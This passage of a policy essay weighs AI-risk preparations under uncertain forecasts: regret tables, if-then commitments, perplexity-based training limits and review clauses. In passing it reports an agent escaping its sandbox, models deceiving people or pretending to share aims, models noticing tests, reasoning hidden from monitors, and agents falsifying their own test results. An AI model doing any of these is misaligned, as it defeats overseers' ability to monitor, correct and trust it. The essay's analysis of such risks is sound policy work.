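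A fast arrival weakens late work in particular. If late work prevents 30% of the loss when people have warning and nothing when they don't, the model's figure of 10% implies a two-in-three chance of no useful warning. Hanson would put that chance far lower, while the AI Futures Project would put it higher, at least for the step from human-level AI to something much more capable. A very fast arrival would also undermine early work that takes years to finish, so it favours starting early only on work that people can finish in time.

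How much people can do late depends on what they did before. The Covid-19 vaccines were a successful late response that relied on years of earlier research. Britain's contact tracers had no such foundation. A successful late response may therefore be a poor argument for waiting if much of the work was done early.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest on the question of how much harm preparation does, and this is also the question on which the answer varies most from one measure to another. Funding AI safety research is as different from licensing AI developers as making the swine flu vaccine was from giving it to people, and evidence that justifies funding the research may fall well short of justifying licensing.

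## Which preparations keep their value when the forecast is wrong?

People who disagree about a forecast can still agree on a measure if it does acceptably well in every future that any of them expects. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, a systematic method of searching for such measures.

### Choosing a plan without choosing a forecast

The method goes back to the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall that they were separately studying climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies, both too uncertain for ordinary forecasting. Their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how an imperfect computer model could still inform decisions about future wars. *Shaping the next one hundred years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out the method they developed.

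A conventional planner works out the likeliest future and picks the plan that does best in it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast this with their own approach, which has roughly four steps:

1. List the candidate plans, including doing nothing.
2. Run each plan through many possible futures, usually with a computer model that can try thousands of combinations of assumptions.
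3. Find the futures in which each plan fails, and what those futures have in common.
4. Revise the plans to fix the failures, then run them again.

One way to compare plans is by *regret*, the gap between a plan's result and the best result any of the plans achieves in the same future. A plan with low regret in every future is robust, even if it is never the best.

For example, suppose a danger would do 100 units of damage if it came soon, and hurried emergency measures would reduce that to 90. A government has three options. A tailored plan costs 20 and cuts the damage to 20, but only if the danger takes the expected form. General capacity, such as trained staff and laboratories, costs 10 and cuts the damage to 50 in either form. Waiting costs nothing. If the danger comes decades later, the government will have time to buy the right tailored plan, so any earlier spending is an extra cost.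 The table gives the total cost of each plan, with its regret in brackets.

| Plan | Soon, as expected | Soon, in another form | Decades later | Never | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored plan | 40 (0) | 110 (50) | 60 (20) | 20 (20) | 50 |
| General capacity | 60 (20) | 60 (0) | 50 (10) | 10 (10) | 20 |
| Wait | 90 (50) | 90 (30) | 40 (0) | 0 (0) | 50 |

If the four futures have chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a planner who prepares only for the most likely one will choose the tailored plan, which costs 63 on average. General capacity costs 53 on average, even though it is the best plan in only one of the four futures.

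The best choice still depends on the probabilities. With these numbers, waiting does best on average if the chance that the danger comes soon is below 25%. The tailored plan does best if the expected future is more than about 54% likely and the other three are equally likely. A confident sceptic and a confident forecaster could therefore both reject general capacity without making an arithmetic mistake. General capacity appeals most to people who have limited trust in their own forecasts, and the record of long-range forecasting suggests that most people should be similarly cautious.

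The fourth step, revising the plans, is often the most useful. The government could build general capacity now and buy the tailored plan only after a sign reveals the danger's form. If the sign comes in time, the total cost is 10 + 20 + 20, or 50, in both futures where the danger comes soon. Popper, Lempert and Bankes recommend policies that change with circumstances in this way in *Shaping the Future* (2005). Their example from climate policy is a "safety valve", which ensures that emissions fall but limits the cost.

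A table can't protect planners from futures they leave out of it. For example, British officials who tested their plans only against severe flu and a small SARS outbreak would have missed any weakness that appeared only in an outbreak between the two.

### Five AI measures in four futures

We can use the same futures to compare measures for AI. In the "expected" form, the most dangerous systems come from the largest training runs, at a few big companies. "Another form" might be a model that needs much less computing power, or one that gets most of its abilities from later training.

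| Measure | Soon, as expected | Soon, in another form | Decades later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules tied to large training runs | Cover the right companies | Miss some dangerous models | Probably obsolete | Some wasted paperwork |
| Testing and monitoring capacity | Gives warning | Gives warning once testers adapt | Useful if funding lasts | Some skills transfer to other software |
| Incident reporting | Helps if small failures come first | May reveal the new form | Leaves a long record | Still finds ordinary faults |
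| Stronger cyber and biological defences | Limit some kinds of attack | Limit some kinds of attack | Need regular renewal | Still protect against criminals and natural diseases |
| A halt to development | Gains time if nearly everyone complies | Gains time only if its definition covers the new form | Delays benefits for decades, or collapses first | People lose the benefits for nothing |

Legislators favour rules tied to training runs because a company can tell in advance whether they apply. Frontier AI laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure. But on 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with less, including some among the most capable anywhere. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish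 added that a rule based on this threshold alone would not cover the Hugging Face incident.

Anthropic wants the threshold lowered to 10²⁵, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most rivals'. That would help only for a while. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, as the research on Cotra's forecast suggested, they would offset a tenfold cut in about 27 months. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosure also weakens plans for treaties enforced by inspectors watching large computing centres. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the very largest Claude models to have used more than 10²⁶.

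Testing and monitoring have the broadest support. The AI Futures Project and its critics Narayanan and Kapoor both want more openness from AI companies, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have. If AI advances less than forecast, the main loss is some years of specialists' salaries. METR's study of Anthropic changed several forecasters' minds within days, which is some evidence that such work is useful. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check much of the basis for METR's conclusions.

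Incident reporting is cheap, and the outside evaluators at Anthropic are supposed to do it. The best evidence for it is from medicine, where the CDC's tracking of side effects revealed the harm from the swine flu vaccine. Like resilience in general, reporting helps only if people can recover from the first serious failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience applies most directly to better cyber and biological defences. A hospital that patches its software is safer from criminals whether or not they use AI. A government can still buy the wrong defences, as Britain did with its flu drugs. Cyber and biological defences also protect less against losing control of an AI system, because a capable system can look for another route of attack when one is closed.

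A halt is the most controversial measure. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Supporters of a halt reply that no other measure gains time for safety research if the danger is close. If the danger never comes because AI disappoints, people lose little by having stopped, but if AI would have been both powerful and safe, they lose new medicines and years of economic growth. The only practical evidence comes from short pauses at single companies, which don't show whether rival countries could keep to a long one. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for a time in September 2026, after an agent escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it was being trained. In November, Anthropic's chief executive,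 Dario Amodei, postponed the company's next big training run by at least six weeks.

### Promising now to act later

An if-then commitment provides some of the benefit of a burdensome measure before the measure has to be taken. Karnofsky (2024) gave the standard form: if an AI model has ability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay releasing the model if necessary. For example, X might be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and Y might be protection that stops users from getting that help and thieves from copying the model.

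If-then commitments are attractive because sceptics can sign them too. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), also by Karnofsky, points out that people don't have to agree on whether a danger is close, only on what to do if it appears. If AI disappoints and the danger never appears, nobody has to pay for the safeguards, apart from the cost of testing for the danger and designing the safeguards in advance.

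At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks of this kind. According to *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), they also promised to assess risks before and during training where appropriate, and to be open about how they were keeping their promises unless that would reveal too much. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks before the summit.

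Companies have since had to act on some of these promises. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised its own rating for such risks to "high" the same year. These cases show that a commitment can lead a company to add safeguards, but not that it would lead one to give up a valuable product, since both companies kept selling the models.

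By late 2026 the companies had become more interested in limiting development itself, because the main worry had shifted from what customers might do with a model to what models might do inside the company that built them. Limiting development requires a sign of general ability, and the companies disagree about which to use.

### Can one number serve as the sign?

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He also published the company's scores. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

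During its first stage of training, a model reads part of a text and gives a probability to each possible next "token", a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two rise and fall together.

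Pachocki argues that progress on this one task is the main source of new and surprising abilities. Ordinary tests become useless once models get nearly everything right, and they can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to test. Developers can also measure loss before the second stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards to carry out tasks. On OpenAI's own code, loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass a common limit until they have better ways to monitor AI.

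OpenAI's proposal left the hardest parts open. It did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the losses of Anthropic's models and listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 gives the fullest account of his figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

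The first drawback is that loss misses everything a model learns in the second stage. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. This is the most convincing of the three objections, because the loss figures come from OpenAI itself and the same thing happened with three successive Claude models.

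Kaplan's second point is that developers could make the number look worse while giving up almost nothing, for instance by changing how they finish the first stage or by training partly on a different task. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, whereas a company that deliberately did badly on tests of useful work would have to weaken its product or lie. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter "Z", which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch anything so crude, but that it may be unclear whether some subtler changes count as cheating.

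Even honestly reported scores can be hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 130. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65. A limit on average loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic first, which gives it a reason to dislike the idea. An outside body could fix this by giving every company the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

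The third drawback is that companies unable to improve the first stage would probably push harder on the second, where flawed tests can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, those with a stronger first stage misbehaved less, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan called this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Evidence from four models at one company is also too limited to settle which stage is riskier. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that a model with a stronger first stage can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so nobody can read it. Kaplan accepts that this happens but hopes that better models will also make better monitors.

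Larsen and colleagues agree with several of these criticisms and add that companies would keep discovering better methods while a limit held, without using them, so AI capabilities could jump when the limit was lifted or someone broke it. They still favour the proposal, because a delay has some value and an imperfect standard can be amended, but they would like it more if it also limited research on training methods. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose instead measuring the computing power a company uses to make AI more capable. They would include doubtful cases in that measure, so that a company gains little by renaming its projects.

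Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research is done by AI. Several signs are harder to fake than one, but companies would also have to decide how many must appear before they act. Suppose there are four independent signs, each of which appears in 70% of cases with a real danger and 10% of cases without one.

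| When the company acts | Real dangers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sign appears | 99% | 34% |
| At least two appear | 92% | 5% |
| All four appear | 24% | 0.01% |

Real signs would do worse than this because they all come from the same models and can fail together. But the example suggests that requiring two of several signs would be better than relying on perplexity alone or waiting for every measure to agree.

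### When the sign comes too late, or the promise changes

A sign is useful only if it appears early enough to act on. In the earlier example, if a government buys the tailored plan too late for it to help, it pays 80 in total, 20 more than if it had relied on general capacity alone.

AI companies may have very little time to prepare. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, the loss would fall from 0.732 to the top of Pachocki's window in two and a half months, compared with about 17 months at the old rate. An agreement that took a year to negotiate would be in time at the old rate but far too late at the faster one.

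Commitments that apply only when a company releases a model take effect even later. By September 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 on its index, while its best public model scored 179.4. By November, it had an internal model that scored 186.3. Kaplan supports a waiting period of some days before a company uses a new internal model for AI research, so that evaluators can test it.

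*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the signs have already appeared. It suggests that people writing a commitment in 2020 would have promised to stop if AI deceived people or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done such things, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. The choice of signs benefits from hindsight, since somebody writing in 2020 might equally have named signs that still haven't appeared, and some of the deception took place in artificial tests. But the post identifies a real weakness, which is that people get used to each new ability and move the line a little further away. A written commitment is supposed to prevent this.

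A similar objection applies to treaties. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* recommends that countries agree now to halt development if AI comes close to escaping control. One critic asked whether this meant to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". Such a treaty is safe only if it halts development well before AI can escape control, and nobody knows at what point AI could do so.

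A company that makes a promise can usually change it. Anthropic has rewritten its framework to add risk reports, a roadmap and more outside review, and has dropped some of its original requirements. OpenAI's 2025 revision allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Both changes are defensible, because the first frameworks had design flaws and one company's restraint may achieve little if others carry on. But a company that can loosen its promise in response to competitors will probably do so when the promise is hardest to keep.

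Putting the promise into law would make it harder to weaken, but also harder to correct if the sign turned out to be wrong, as the 10²⁶ threshold did. A compromise would be to let a company change its sign only after publishing its reasons and getting an outside evaluator to agree, and to keep applying the old sign to any model it had already begun to train.

### Review dates and expiry clauses

A review date requires someone to reconsider a measure by a set time. An expiry clause ends the measure at that time unless legislators renew it. Either would have helped in 1976, when nobody had said what evidence would justify stopping the vaccination programme.

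The potential gain from repealing unsuitable rules early is large when a rule has a good chance of being wrong. Suppose a rule has a 40% chance of suiting the technology, and produces a gain of 5 units a year if it does and a loss of 3 units a year if it doesn't. Over ten years, the average gain is 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 30, or only 2 units. If legislators always repeal an unsuitable rule after two years, the average gain rises to 16.4 units. Even if they also let a suitable rule lapse at that point one time in five, the average gain is still 13.2 units.

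In practice, legislators may not repeal a temporary measure when it comes up for review. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 had a two-year limit on most of its temporary powers and required members of parliament to vote every six months on keeping them. Members voted to keep the powers each time, although ministers dropped some over that time. A review works better if the law states in advance what would count as success and assigns it to people who don't run the measure.

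California's law requires a state department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. This is a sensible response to the problem McCandlish raised, but a year may be too long to wait. At the recent rate, OpenAI's loss would fall as much in one year as it used to fall in seven. Legislators could add an early review triggered by a particular event, such as a serious incident involving a model below the threshold. Without such a plan, they end up making changes under pressure, as the European Union did when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

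Expiry dates suit measures that restrict people, such as a halt or a licensing scheme, because these do the most harm if the danger never comes. They suit testing teams and laboratories less well. If the danger comes decades later, a legislature could let their funding lapse during the many quiet years before it, and trained staff are slow to replace. A review that continues their funding unless somebody makes a case against it is probably safer.

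### Is general preparation too thin?

General measures appeal to people with different forecasts partly because such measures require little commitment from anyone. Someone who expects a severe and specific danger can fairly object that a country could build laboratories, collect incident reports and repair its software, and still have no way to control a superintelligence.

The regret table partly supports this objection. Suppose the danger would do ten times as much damage and everything else stays the same. If it comes soon and as expected, general capacity now leaves a total cost of 510, against 220 for the tailored plan, so the largest regret for general capacity rises from 20 to 290. Buying both for 30 keeps the government's regret to at most 30 in all four futures. At the original level of damage, buying both was worse than buying general capacity alone, which had a largest regret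 of 20. When the possible loss is very large compared with the cost of preparing, planners should buy both general and specific preparations.

Buying both is much harder to justify when the specific measure is very expensive. If AI turned out to be safe, a halt to its development would cost far more than the 20 units in this example, so the same arithmetic doesn't automatically support a halt. The argument is stronger for specific research, such as ways to detect whether a model is deceiving its developers, and for better protection against theft of the most capable models.

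A robust plan can also consist of specific preparations. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) used robust decision making to stress-test plans for stocking munitions. An army has to hold particular weapons, so its planners look for a mix that would serve in many different wars. For AI, the equivalent would be preparing for several specific failures at once. One team might rehearse shutting down every copy of a model that is spreading between computers, while another plans for a stolen model and a third for an agent that has falsified its own test results.
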